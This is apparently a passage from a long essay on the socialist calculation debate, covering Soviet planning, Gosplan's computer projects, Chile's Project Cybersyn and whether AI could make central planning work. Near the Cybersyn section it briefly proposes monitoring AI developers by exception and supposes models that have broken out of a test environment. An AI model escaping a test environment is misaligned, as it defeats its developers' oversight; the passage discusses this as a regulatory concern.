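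Gosplan tried to collect a real table of this kind in 1972 and 1973. It told every ministry to supply its coefficients, the numbers in *A*. According to Kushnirsky, the ministries' institutes calculated them by dividing the inputs a ministry was asking for by the output it hoped to produce. Any padding in the requests would therefore have gone into the table. But the project failed because the coefficients no longer applied whenever Gosplan changed a ministry's target, and Gosplan thought recalculating them each time wasn't worth it.

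Gosplan's staff also objected to Leontief's method on principle. A material balance compares one figure from producers with another from users, while an input-output table derives one from the other, so the older method contained a check that Leontief's lacked. The check was weak, because if producers understate what they can make and users overstate what they need, the balance shows a shortage but not who caused it.

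### Kantorovich's shadow prices

An input-output table allows for only one way to make each good, whereas Mises had asked how a planner could choose between several. Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, found a method for making such choices in 1939, while working on a production problem for the plywood industry. The method, now called linear programming, finds the most valuable plan possible with the available inputs, provided that outputs rise in proportion to inputs.

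Suppose a plant has 100 hours of machine time and 80 tonnes of steel. A boiler takes 2 hours and 1 tonne, a water tank takes 1 hour and 1 tonne, and the planners value a boiler at 5 points and a tank at 3. The best plan is 20 boilers and 60 tanks, worth 280 points. With one more hour of machine time, the plant could make 21 boilers and 59 tanks, worth 282. With one more tonne of steel instead, it could make 19 boilers and 62 tanks, worth 281. The shadow price of an input is the value of one more unit of it, so here an hour is worth 2 points and a tonne is worth 1. An engineer who can save an hour of machine time by using an extra 1.5 tonnes of steel can tell from these prices that he should, since the hour is worth 2 points and the steel only 1.5.

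This is a better answer to Mises than Lange's, because the planner does not have to wait for shortages to appear. But the planners had to supply the 5 and the 3. The statistician Shalizi (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012) notes that Kantorovich avoided this difficulty by assuming someone had already fixed the proportions in which the economy should produce its goods. Shalizi replies that someone still has to decide on either the values or the proportions.

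The method also depends on what the plant reports. If the manager hides 10 of his 100 machine hours, the best plan falls to 10 boilers and 70 tanks, worth 260 points, and the shadow prices do not change. Planners can allow for random errors in their data, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie about their resources.

Officials were slow to accept any of this. Kantorovich wrote his main book on the subject in 1943, but it did not appear until 1959. Cottrell and Cockshott write that orthodox critics kept attacking his ideas even after he shared the Lenin Prize in 1965, and that his techniques remained marginal to Gosplan's work.

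### Gosplan's automated system

Gosplan began work on an Automated System of Planning Calculations (ASPR, from its Russian initials) in the late 1960s. The design had more than fifty subsystems, and its promoters said it would replace most planning calculations with optimization. The official in charge later estimated that plain data processing made up about 90% of the calculations in annual plans.

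Kushnirsky reviewed some of the ASPR documents between 1976 and 1978 and found it hard to tell what they were for. He had a personal grievance, because in 1973 a leading designer had rebuffed his suggestion to start the project with a single subsystem for the main national figures. Gosplan set up such a subsystem seven years later, and the other teams then had to redefine their problems to fit it. But ASPR's chief designer, Lebedinskii, admitted much the same faults. The teams had worked separately, nobody had created a common database, and staff still had to process some figures by hand when moving them between computers.

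Two of the reasons Kushnirsky gives are relevant to any agency that wants to automate its work. Gosplan would pay only for programs that reproduced its existing methods, so the supply subsystem had to copy every feature of a rationing system that some economists thought should be abolished. The planners also coordinated much of their work through experience and personal contacts that they had never written down, so the programmers could not code them. Hayek had attributed this kind of knowledge to people on the spot, but Gosplan's own offices also depended on it.

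### Glushkov's national network

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, proposed linking computers in factories and government agencies across the country. He expected the network to reduce administrative staff and make some agencies unnecessary, according to Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026). He foresaw that this would cause friction and suggested a powerful new agency to push the change through. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, never supported him.

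Viktor Glushkov, who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a larger version in 1962. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would have had a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local terminals. Mota Iria explains in *Cybernetics in the service of the plan* that it was meant to collect primary data directly from production units and to reduce the number of reports. The state would still have made its decisions by plan, but ministries would have lost control of what the centre knew about their factories, because the factories would have sent their figures straight to the network.

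Glushkov asked for at least 100 billion rubles, which P2P Foundation's *OGAS* converts to $850 billion in 2016 dollars. He expected the investment made in the first fifteen years to return five times its cost. On 1 October 1970 he presented the plan to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, with promised backing from the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, according to the New East Digital Archive. The Politburo refused the money. The Central Statistical Administration was to run the network, which the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw as a threat to his own ministry. A party congress the following year approved only more local information systems, which grew into a patchwork. Glushkov's next, more modest network also got too little money, and nobody completed it.

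*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016), which draws on archives and dozens of interviews, blames the failure on unregulated competition among Soviet institutions. The American state, by contrast, paid researchers to cooperate on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. *The Soviet Internet* (Peters, 2016), a conference paper, dismisses technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military had working networks. This seems too quick, since a military network that connects a limited number of sites for a few purposes does not prove that the country could have kept 20,000 terminals supplied with economic data. A census in January 1970 counted about 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Even in the 1980s, Soviet telephone lines were often too poor to carry data. In 1987 the CIA reported that the Soviets had only begun to create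 distributed systems for optimal planning.

Another archival study, *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* (2022), finds that each agency wanted to lead the project and define it in its own favour, though officials did not object to computers themselves. Hardware and software were also weak, and nobody could turn national planning into a clear algorithm. The study concludes that the main obstacle was a "lack of command in the command economy". Both accounts describe agencies fighting over who would control the system, and they differ mainly on whether the system would have worked without the fight. ASPR's failure supports the 2022 study on this point. Gosplan was both sponsor and customer of ASPR, so it did not need Garbuzov's consent to every part, yet it still failed to produce a common database.

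### What managers reported

Even a complete network would have depended on the figures that factories reported. Until 1965 Gosplan judged a factory mainly by the gross value of its output, including unfinished goods. Kushnirsky writes that managers understated their unfinished goods when the plan was being drawn up and overstated them when reporting results. A factory could also meet its target by accumulating unfinished products. A reform in 1965 switched the main measure to sales revenue, which solved this particular problem because managers then had to find buyers.

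Managers also hoarded supplies because they could not count on the next delivery. Cottrell and Cockshott cite research on the management software that the state introduced in factories from the late 1960s. Its designers wanted factories to keep minimal stocks and estimate their capacity realistically, but a factory did better if it collected as many supplies as possible and understated its capacity. The factories largely rejected the software.

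Planners made matters worse by basing the next target on the last result. Suppose a plant can make 110 units, its target is 100, and the manager gets a bonus for meeting it. If he makes 110, next year's target may be 110, and a single late delivery will cost him the bonus. If he makes 101, he is safe this year and next, but Gosplan concludes that the plant can make only about 101. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Gosplan set its norms for materials similarly, by taking past use and correcting for greater efficiency, so factories knew that if they saved steel this year, they would get less of it next year.

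Hurwicz's theory deals with false messages like these, and replacing the people who sent them would have changed little. Residua's *On Partial Ignorance* (1980) quotes the British economist Michael Ellman, who noted that the Soviet press had long exposed individual cases of waste and blamed individual bureaucrats. Ellman thought the real cause was an inadequate theory of how planners make decisions. Kushnirsky likewise considered most planners competent and thought that, where the economic principles do not work, a sage would do little better than a fool. Neither gives a figure for the total amount of padding, so their accounts don't show how much of the Soviet Union's waste it explains.

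The centre also distorted its own information. A censor told Kushnirsky not to publish economic forecasts while the authorities were considering the guidelines for the 1976–1980 plan. He later received permission on condition that his forecasts did not contradict the approved figures. Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, confirms that Soviet economists could cite only statistics that the authorities had published or approved, however distorted. Collecting good data was laborious even where nobody was hiding it. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, an essay on Soviet mathematical planning, quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90% of his time cleaning data.

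ASPR's designers knew that ministries were unreliable sources, so they decided to collect figures directly from the enterprises. But the enterprises had the same reasons to misreport, and the nearly 50,000 industrial ones alone were far too many to inspect closely. An authority that supervised the five best-equipped AI developers could keep inspectors at each one. It would still have to avoid the ratchet, because developers that get stricter limits than their rivals for reporting dangerous capabilities will learn not to look for them.

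### Whether faster computers would have been enough

In "The Computer and the Market" (1967), Lange declared Hayek refuted and proposed solving the equations on a computer within a second. Boettke and Candela, in *Problem with Technosocialism*, quote his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Lange acknowledged that some problems might be too large for any computer, and that planners would still have to use the market for those.

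The size of the problem depends on what the computer has to calculate. Cottrell and Cockshott considered an economy with 10 million products and a machine that could do a billion multiplications a second, a speed within reach of the supercomputers of 1992. They wanted to calculate how many hours of labour each product contains, directly and through its inputs, which takes the same kind of arithmetic as the example of steel and machines. Shalizi considered Kantorovich's harder task of choosing the best plan. He started from 12 million products, an estimate for the Soviet Union in 1983, and generously assumed that a desktop computer could handle that many variables in one second.

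| Task | Size | Time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up inputs, solving the equations directly | 10 million products | Over 30,000 years | Cottrell and Cockshott |
| Add up inputs, correcting in rounds | 10 million products | About 1 minute | Cottrell and Cockshott |
| Choose the best plan | 12 million variables | 1 second (assumed) | Shalizi |
| Choose the best plan for 1,000 places | 12 billion variables | About 1,000 years | Shalizi |

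Cottrell and Cockshott save so much time by skipping the zeros in *A*, which make up most of its entries because most products use only a few hundred others directly. Shalizi's last estimate increases so much because the planner has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, since a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow. The known upper bound on the time needed grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5, so a thousand times as many variables can take about 30 billion times as long.

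When readers objected that Cockshott had shown central planning to be feasible, Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott had solved a different problem. Adding up the inputs is easy once someone has decided how much of everything to produce and by which method, but those decisions are the hard part. Shalizi is right about the difference, but Cottrell and Cockshott do not claim to find the best plan. They say a good feasible plan is enough, since no real market reaches the best one either. Faster hardware would also weaken Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years, since, as he pointed out himself, a computer a thousand times faster would reduce it to about one.

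Cottrell and Cockshott also offer an answer to the question of values. In their scheme, workers receive a token for each hour of work, and shops adjust each consumer good's price in tokens until it sells out. If a good that took 2 hours to make sells for 3 tokens, the planners make more of it. The planners therefore do not need to know in advance what consumers want, which Cottrell and Cockshott thought Lange's instant solution required. A factory would have to meet its target within a fixed budget of labour, which would give it a reason to economize. But before the budget is fixed, a factory gains by exaggerating the hours it needs. Cottrell and Cockshott accept the general point. They write, in a passage that Boettke and Candela quote, that planners need measures and incentives that make it "in people's interest to supply accurate information".

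More recent work has made the calculation easier without removing this condition. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. His planner would recalculate every night from data that factories and citizens send in. He assumes that cooperating is in everyone's interest.

### Rockets and weapons

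Soviet direction worked in some sectors. Cottrell and Cockshott point out that the early plans built a heavy industry, and an arms industry capable of defeating Nazi Germany, faster than any capitalist country had, though this took very great sacrifices. Those plans set relatively few key targets, and planners overcame the frequent large mismatches between supply and demand by pouring in more labour and materials. The space programme later did well for similar reasons.

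Shalizi thinks planning is entirely possible with good data, an unambiguous goal and a limited problem, and these cases fit those conditions. A rocket either reaches orbit or does not, so a manager cannot exaggerate the result. The army was also a single customer that could test a weapon and reject it. A limit on training compute also has a clear goal, but the authority would have to get the data from developers who may not want to supply it.

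Even with priority, Soviet microelectronics, which the state concentrated at Zelenograd near Moscow, stayed behind the West. Not every sector could have priority. The favoured industries took what they needed and left the rest for consumer goods, so they succeeded partly by taking resources from the sectors that failed. Without meaningful prices for steel or engineers, nobody could say how many flats or pairs of shoes the country gave up to build a rocket. Mises had said that a socialist state would be unable to make this comparison.

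## Chile's Project Cybersyn

A small team built Project Cybersyn in Chile between 1971 and 1973 to warn managers and officials when something was going wrong in a state-owned factory. This was a narrower task than helping a planning office set quantities, which Soviet reformers wanted computers to do. The project still has admirers among socialists, and Shalizi suspects in his notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that this is partly because of the photographs of its futuristic control room.

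Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in 1970 and began to nationalize industry while keeping Chile's constitution and civil liberties. By the end of 1971, the state controlled more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies (Medina 2015, *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*). The government had little experience of running companies. In July 1971, Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, the state development corporation, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer. Beer, who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to the management of firms, arrived in Santiago in November.

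Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the main history of the project, explains a principle Beer took from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, that a controller needs as wide a range of responses as the system has ways of behaving. Suppose a factory can break down in 1,000 ways, each with its own remedy, and a ministry knows 10 remedies. The ministry can try to learn the other 990, for every factory in the country, or it can leave most repairs to the people who work there, as Beer preferred. He thought a manager could regulate the factory as a "black box" by watching what went in and what came out, without knowing everything that happened inside. Hayek had reached a similar conclusion about who should decide, but he relied on prices to connect these decisions, while Beer relied on messages and alarms.

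### What ran and what remained a prototype

Chile's national computer centre had four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could offer Beer time on only one, so the team could not put a computer in every factory. Instead it used telex machines, which send typed text over telephone lines and similar links. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract adapted from Medina's book, reports that the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed.

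The consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of the statistical software in London, and the computer centre sent out its first results in mid-March 1972, four months after Beer arrived. Chilean engineers worked on a permanent version, which took longer because specialists had to study every nationalized enterprise and decide which figures the software should track.

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
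|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network between state enterprises and CORFO | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Software that tested factory figures for unusual changes | Running, with a delay of days |
| CHECO | Model of the national economy for trying out policies | Some models, apparently never used for a decision |
| Operations room | Place for officials to view the figures and decide | Prototype |

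The operations room is the part of Cybersyn most people have seen in pictures, but it did the least. Its screens were not connected to the computer. They showed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Allende visited the prototype at the end of 1972. In September 1973 he asked the team to move the room to the presidential palace, but Shalizi concludes from Medina's account that Allende mainly wanted to be closer to the hub of the telex network.

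### The path of an alert

Beer's design for the factories worked as follows:

1. Engineers visit a plant, draw a flowchart of its inputs and outputs, choose a few indicators and decide what range of values is normal for each.
2. Every day the plant sends its readings by telex to CORFO, which passes them to the computer centre. Typical indicators were raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers present, which the team treated as a measure of their satisfaction.
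3. Cyberstride tests whether each new reading fits the pattern of the earlier ones.
4. If it does not, the plant hears first and has a set time to deal with the problem.
5. If the problem continues, the alert goes up to the next level of management.

This is monitoring by exception. The people at the top look only at unexpected results that the level below has failed to correct. All other decisions stay with the plants, including how much to produce on an ordinary day.

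The third step is hard because one odd reading may mean nothing. The Cyberstride software had to classify an odd reading as a temporary anomaly, a sudden lasting change, or the start of a steady or accelerating trend. It used a Bayesian method, which revises the probability of each explanation as new data arrive.

Suppose that a plant's output index has averaged 100, with normal day-to-day variation (a standard deviation) of 4, and that on Monday it drops to 90. For simplicity, assume the drop is either a one-day dip or a lasting fall to 90, and that four out of five such drops are one-day dips. Monday's reading fits both explanations equally well, so the odds of a lasting fall are 1 to 4. A reading of 92 on Tuesday would be about 6.5 times as likely after a lasting fall as after a one-day dip, so it would raise the odds of a lasting fall to 1.6 to 1.

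| Day | Reading | Odds of a lasting fall | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Tuesday | 92 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| Wednesday | 91 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

If Tuesday's reading had been 101, the probability would have fallen below 1%. An official who reacts on Monday will be wrong four times out of five, and to be 95% sure he has to wait until Wednesday. A faster computer does not shorten this wait, but more frequent readings might.

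### Delays and resistance in the factories

Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, recalls that data and reports also arrived with a few days' delay, which the team called "almost real time". Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*, does not regard this as a serious failure. Shalizi does, and calls the software a complete flop at its intended purpose of catching problems early. He seems right about the plants, since a manager who had run out of fuel would know it days before the report arrived. The delay mattered less to the government, whose older reports were long printed documents based on monthly or yearly data.

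Managers were busy, and many doubted that the system was worth the effort of full compliance. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* reports that Espejo and his colleague Benadof had no authority to make them comply, and it describes changing people's behaviour as at least as difficult as building the network or writing the software. Late or missing readings could also make the system's alerts worse, which would give managers even less reason to send readings.

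Beer wanted workers to build the models of their own factories because he thought nobody knew a plant better. Espejo remembers engineers agreeing on the indicators with managers and workers. Medina's history describes a much smaller role for workers and compares the engineers' methods to the time studies that private employers had used to tighten their control of labour. If the engineers did leave workers out, the models lacked some of the local knowledge that Beer had hoped to use.

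The plants' time to respond was also poorly protected. Medina found in the project's telexes that when the software flagged a reading, staff told the enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo at the same time. Plants therefore kept their autonomy only as long as officials who already knew about a problem chose not to intervene. Beer's safeguard relied on office procedure, so a later government could have dropped it without changing the software.

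Shalizi raises another problem, which he did not find in Medina's book. Managers could alter their readings to hide trouble, to exaggerate it in the hope of getting help, or to win easier goals. Nobody seems to have studied whether Chilean managers did this. They probably had less to gain from it than Soviet managers did, because Cybersyn did not set their targets. The temptation would have grown if officials had begun to hand out supplies or promotions based on the readings.

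### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners stopped work in a national strike against the government, which had to find another way to move food, fuel and materials around a country more than 5,000 kilometres long. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace and separate centres for industry, transport, energy and other sectors. He connected them by telex, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

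Most of the messages were simple. A manager who was running out of fuel told the committee for his industry, which asked other enterprises whether they could spare some. Another manager knew that his raw materials were in the port of Valparaíso but needed a truck to fetch them. Officials also used the network to track the trucks they controlled and find out which roads the strikers had blocked.

Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive. Shalizi accepts that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but he points out that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought senior generals into Allende's cabinet. He also sees no sign that anyone used Cyberstride, the operations room or any principle of cybernetics to direct the trucks. Telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record, and he thinks telegrams would have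 done as well.

It is hard to say how much the telex network added, because other efforts were under way at the same time. Flores had also created a secret telephone network of 84 numbers. Workers kept factories open, adapted machines to new tasks and delivered goods to neighbourhoods themselves. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much less would have reached the factories without the telex machines.

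During the strike, officials acted on passing, local facts, such as an idle truck or a blocked road, without waiting for a price to change. Hayek thought a central office could not use such facts in time. But the officials had a few obvious priorities, as the Soviet rocket programme did. When two plants wanted the same truck, a committee had to judge which needed it more. Officials can make such judgments for fuel and food in an emergency, but the strike gives no reason to think they could do so for every product in an ordinary year.

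### What the coup left unanswered

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and work on Cybersyn ended. Its creators had little chance to check whether their algorithms were correct, and Medina writes that nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term. Nobody can therefore say whether alerts would have prevented many losses once the delays came down, or whether officials would have kept leaving the plants alone.

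FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), a commentary from an American free-market foundation, presents Cybersyn as a failed attempt to coordinate an entire economy and points to the shortages and black markets of the Allende years. But the commentary itself connects the shortages with price controls on thousands of goods and the spread of state ownership, and Cybersyn set no prices or production targets. The United States was also cutting off Chile's credit at the time, which makes it even harder to judge the software by the state of the economy.

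Admirers who describe Cybersyn as a decentralized planning system are also wrong. Shalizi calls that description nonsense, since the software only reported that something was wrong, and managers and officials then had to find a new supplier or another remedy. He compares the system to a modern dashboard. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, views the design more favorably but agrees that the project did not prove that anyone could centrally optimize a national economy.

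Two of Allende's ministers later disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sergio Bitar, who had been minister of mining, came close to the Austrian critique. He argued in Ashby's terms that the government had disturbed the market's self-regulating mechanisms without managing to replace them. Flores came to think that his real difficulty in the cabinet had been persuading other people, which cybernetics had not addressed. During the project, he had already decided that even a finished Cybersyn could do nothing about runaway inflation, falling copper prices or black-market hoarding.

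Espejo's students in Britain rewrote Cybersyn's software for small computers in the late 1970s, and his company installed it at the German chemical firm Hoechst, at 3M and elsewhere. A team in Uruguay used a version to follow economic indicators for the president's office. By Espejo's account, his business clients cared less about the software than about his help in understanding how their organizations worked. These cases suggest that monitoring by exception is useful to a large organization. They provide little evidence about whether it could replace markets, because the companies went on buying and selling at market prices.

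### How much the centre has to know

Cybersyn's design is more useful for AI policy than its results. A centre that looks only for deviations needs far less information than one that sets every quantity.

Suppose 150 enterprises each send 10 readings a day. The computer receives 1,500 numbers, and if 1% look abnormal, people have to examine 15. Now suppose a planner wants to set the output of the same enterprises, each of which makes a single product. Leontief's table for them has 150 × 150 = 22,500 entries. Many will be zero, but the planner has to find out which, and also needs to know final demand and the capacity of every plant.

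Errors also spread less in Cybersyn than in the Soviet example of steel and machines, where one industry's false figure led the planner to order too much of both goods. A false reading from a Chilean plant misled officials about that plant but did not affect the test for any other plant.

The saving depends on someone first establishing what is normal for each plant. In Chile this took a visit to each one, and the results would have gone out of date whenever a plant changed its machines or products. Comparing a plant with its own past also cannot show whether it has always been wasteful. With modern equipment each plant could run the test itself and send only the alerts, as Shalizi notes, but the centre would then depend on the plant to report its own failures.

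An AI regulator could use the same approach, for example by having software look for workloads that differ from what a developer has declared. It would not need to decide which experiments the developer should run. Setting a baseline would be difficult, because a company whose data centres grow almost tenfold in two years, as OpenAI's did, has no stable normal range. The regulator would also have to change Beer's fourth step. A plant that is short of fuel can reasonably have a few days to fix the problem before anyone else hears about it, but a laboratory whose models have broken out of a test environment cannot. It would be right to send that kind of alert to everyone at once, even though doing so weakened the autonomy of Chile's factories.

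## Whether AI could do the planner's work

Beer designed Cybersyn to leave most decisions in the factories. Some writers now think AI could take over those decisions too. Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, argued in August 2026 that AI could serve a socialist planned economy that "was never remotely realistic — until now", according to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the best-developed argument in this direction in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, but they write about who should control assets inside firms and do not call for socialism.

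### A headquarters and two cafés

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in the same chain. It works in three stages:

1. The three parties agree on who will own each café.
2. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what people in her neighbourhood like to eat.
3. They produce, and then bargain over the proceeds.

In the bargaining, each party gets its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds by joining the others, averaged over every order in which they could join. The managers can work together only through headquarters. The two managers and headquarters can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager joins before headquarters, so she adds only what she can earn alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the other two she joins last.

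Two numbers then decide the outcome. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort brings in when headquarters controls both cafés than when it has only hers to work with. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return on her effort that she could still earn without headquarters, from 0 to 1. Let *v* be what one more unit of her effort adds when she works with headquarters and her own café. Leaving out a part that is the same in both cases, her reward for that unit is:

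if headquarters owns both cafés: λ*v*/6

if she owns her café: *v*/6 + α*v*/2

Her reward is larger under central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α (λ > 2.5 if α is 0.5, for example). Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everybody tries harder under central ownership and the chain earns more.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better. It requires that managers work harder when headquarters owns everything, but central ownership can also be better when they work somewhat less hard, provided that headquarters' effort matters enough. A λ below the threshold therefore does not show that local ownership is better.

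To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, and that she cannot pass this knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager, it can use only one café. It then gets no gain from coordination, and the manager's reward under central ownership falls to *v*/6. She has more incentive to invest if she owns the café, while headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns it. Local ownership is therefore better, however much the chain could have gained from coordination.

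AI can make such knowledge transferable. Software turns old records into searchable data, and models learn skills from recordings of people at work and find patterns that no person could list. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Knowledge can also move the other way, and a manager who acquires what headquarters knows may be able to run a café that she could not have run before.

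### How much headquarters can process

Even a headquarters that can obtain all the facts may be unable to think about them all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* managers and a headquarters that can process the affairs of only *K* of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 10 cafés and α = 0.5, the bar falls quickly as headquarters becomes able to handle more of them.

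| Cafés headquarters can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 |

Better AI raises *K*. Models can now take in very long documents at once, look up facts in outside databases and call other programs. This is again only a sufficient condition, and it assumes that coordination multiplies the return by the same λ whichever cafés headquarters combines. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that this assumption is strong.

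A more serious gap is that nobody in the model can lie. It treats knowledge as an asset that headquarters either has or lacks, so a manager cannot supply false information. Soviet managers routinely did. The model therefore shows what a central authority could do with good information, but not whether it would get that information.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that favour local decisions even when AI is very capable. Signals take time to travel, which matters in securities trading and on Mars. Models trained on past data may fail in rare situations, although people's advantage there is likely to shrink. Local decisions may also work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when reacting quickly to local information matters most. Frontier AI research is in such a period, so their model supports centrally directing that research less than it supports centrally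 directing a café chain.

### Planning inside firms

Companies began to centralize decisions with computers long before large language models existed. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a program at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Its central staff then decided which items each store would stock, and in what quantities.

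Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This is weaker evidence, because a chain can also grow by borrowing cheaply or pressing its suppliers for better terms, and a large chain can still leave decisions to its stores. They also cite a small online shop in which Anthropic let a model make every key decision. The shop failed to make a profit and the model made some absurd choices, but that was in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

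Walmart does show that a headquarters can collect and use facts that Hayek thought only the person on the spot could use. This worked partly because the data came from the tills as a by-product of sales, so store managers could not easily pad them the way Soviet managers padded their requests for steel.

But Walmart never had to work out what a lorry or an hour of labour was worth, because it paid prices that other buyers had helped to set. Its customers could also shop elsewhere, so if headquarters misjudged what they wanted, sales would fall, and managers might learn what to stock instead by looking at a rival's shelves. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have no outside prices and no rivals. The success of large firms therefore weakens Hayek's 1945 argument but does little to answer the calculation problem, since Mises had already accepted that a publicly owned firm can calculate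 as long as there is a market around it.

AI companies also plan internally, and not very smoothly. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI budgeted its computing capacity at quarterly meetings, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between meetings. Two years later, Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quoted Brockman as saying that the company's most intense internal conversations were about who gets compute. OpenAI was having these conversations even though it had some of the best AI models in the world.

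### Google's internal auction

Google tried using a market to allocate its own computing resources. Stokely, Winget and colleagues explain in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009) that operators of shared computing systems usually set quotas by hand, based on which teams they consider important. This works for a small system, but as the system grows, the operator needs too much information about what each team wants and what it could do without, and some machines end up overloaded while others stand idle.

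In Google's experiment, the engineering teams bid for capacity instead:

1. Each team lists the bundles it would accept, such as processors, memory and disk space in the same location, and the most it would pay.
2. Google sets a starting price for each resource, higher where the machines are busier.
3. A program works out which bundle each team would choose at those prices.
4. If teams want more of a resource than there is, the program raises its price and returns to step 3. Otherwise the auction ends.

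With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the program took a few minutes. In the preliminary results, teams moved from crowded clusters to emptier ones. Some paid large premiums to stay where they were, because moving would have meant rebuilding their software. Each team's bids showed how hard a move would be, which an operator setting quotas by hand would have had to find out from each team.

The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that a company with plenty of computing power will prefer to plan centrally. It followed Lange's procedure, with the rounds of price changes run inside a computer before anyone moved a machine. Usable prices formed even though one company owned all the hardware, which is further evidence against Mises's claim that capital goods can have prices only if private owners trade them. But somebody at Google still had to decide how much money each team could bid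 in the auction, just as Soviet planners had to decide how many points a boiler was worth. Google could also see what servers and engineers cost outside the company.

### Tacit knowledge

Critics of AI planning often conflate the argument from tacit knowledge with the argument from discovery. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* separates them, and one holds up much better than the other against current AI.

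The essay's example of tacit knowledge is a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she could not list these clues if asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, thought driving was a skill of this kind. The essay concedes that cars now drive themselves, but argues that a driver mostly sees and steers, whereas the bank manager interprets what another person means, with her own reputation at stake. It adds that someone must decide what to record before a model can learn from it, so the data reflect the judgement of the people who chose them.

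This defence has become hard to maintain. A model does not need the bank manager's list of clues if it can learn from recordings of many such meetings and from which loans people repaid. The essay grants that models may absorb tacit knowledge without anyone telling them what to look for. Programming also depends on much unwritten craft, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The remaining objection is that nobody may have recorded the meeting. That can be a serious obstacle, since recording costs money and the business owner may refuse, but it isn't a limit on what a machine can learn.

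The economist Craig Pirrong answered Sandbu in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He argues that AI is tied to its training data and cannot keep up when a machine breaks or a worker finds a better way to use it. This was a fair description of early language models, but a current model can read a factory's maintenance records while running, so it could detect the breakdown the same morning. The worker's improvement is harder to detect because he may keep it to himself.

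In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that one central AI would have the same trouble collecting knowledge as a central planner. It described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", in a passage that the free-market blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Capable models make it easier to collect knowledge that is tacit, local or fleeting, but they help much less with knowledge that its owner would rather keep private.

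### Discovery

Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that better computation cannot replace the competitive process through which people in a market discover things. *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (Conversable Economist, 2023) notes that someone can hold this view and still accept that governments should reduce pollution or support education.

One of the two examples in the Cosmos Institute essay comes from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her crying child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear container. She had both at home but had not thought of combining them. Kirzner argues that having the facts is different from being alert to what one could do with them. But AI is good at searching known facts for combinations nobody has noticed, so a model given a list of what she had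 at home might have suggested making the toy.

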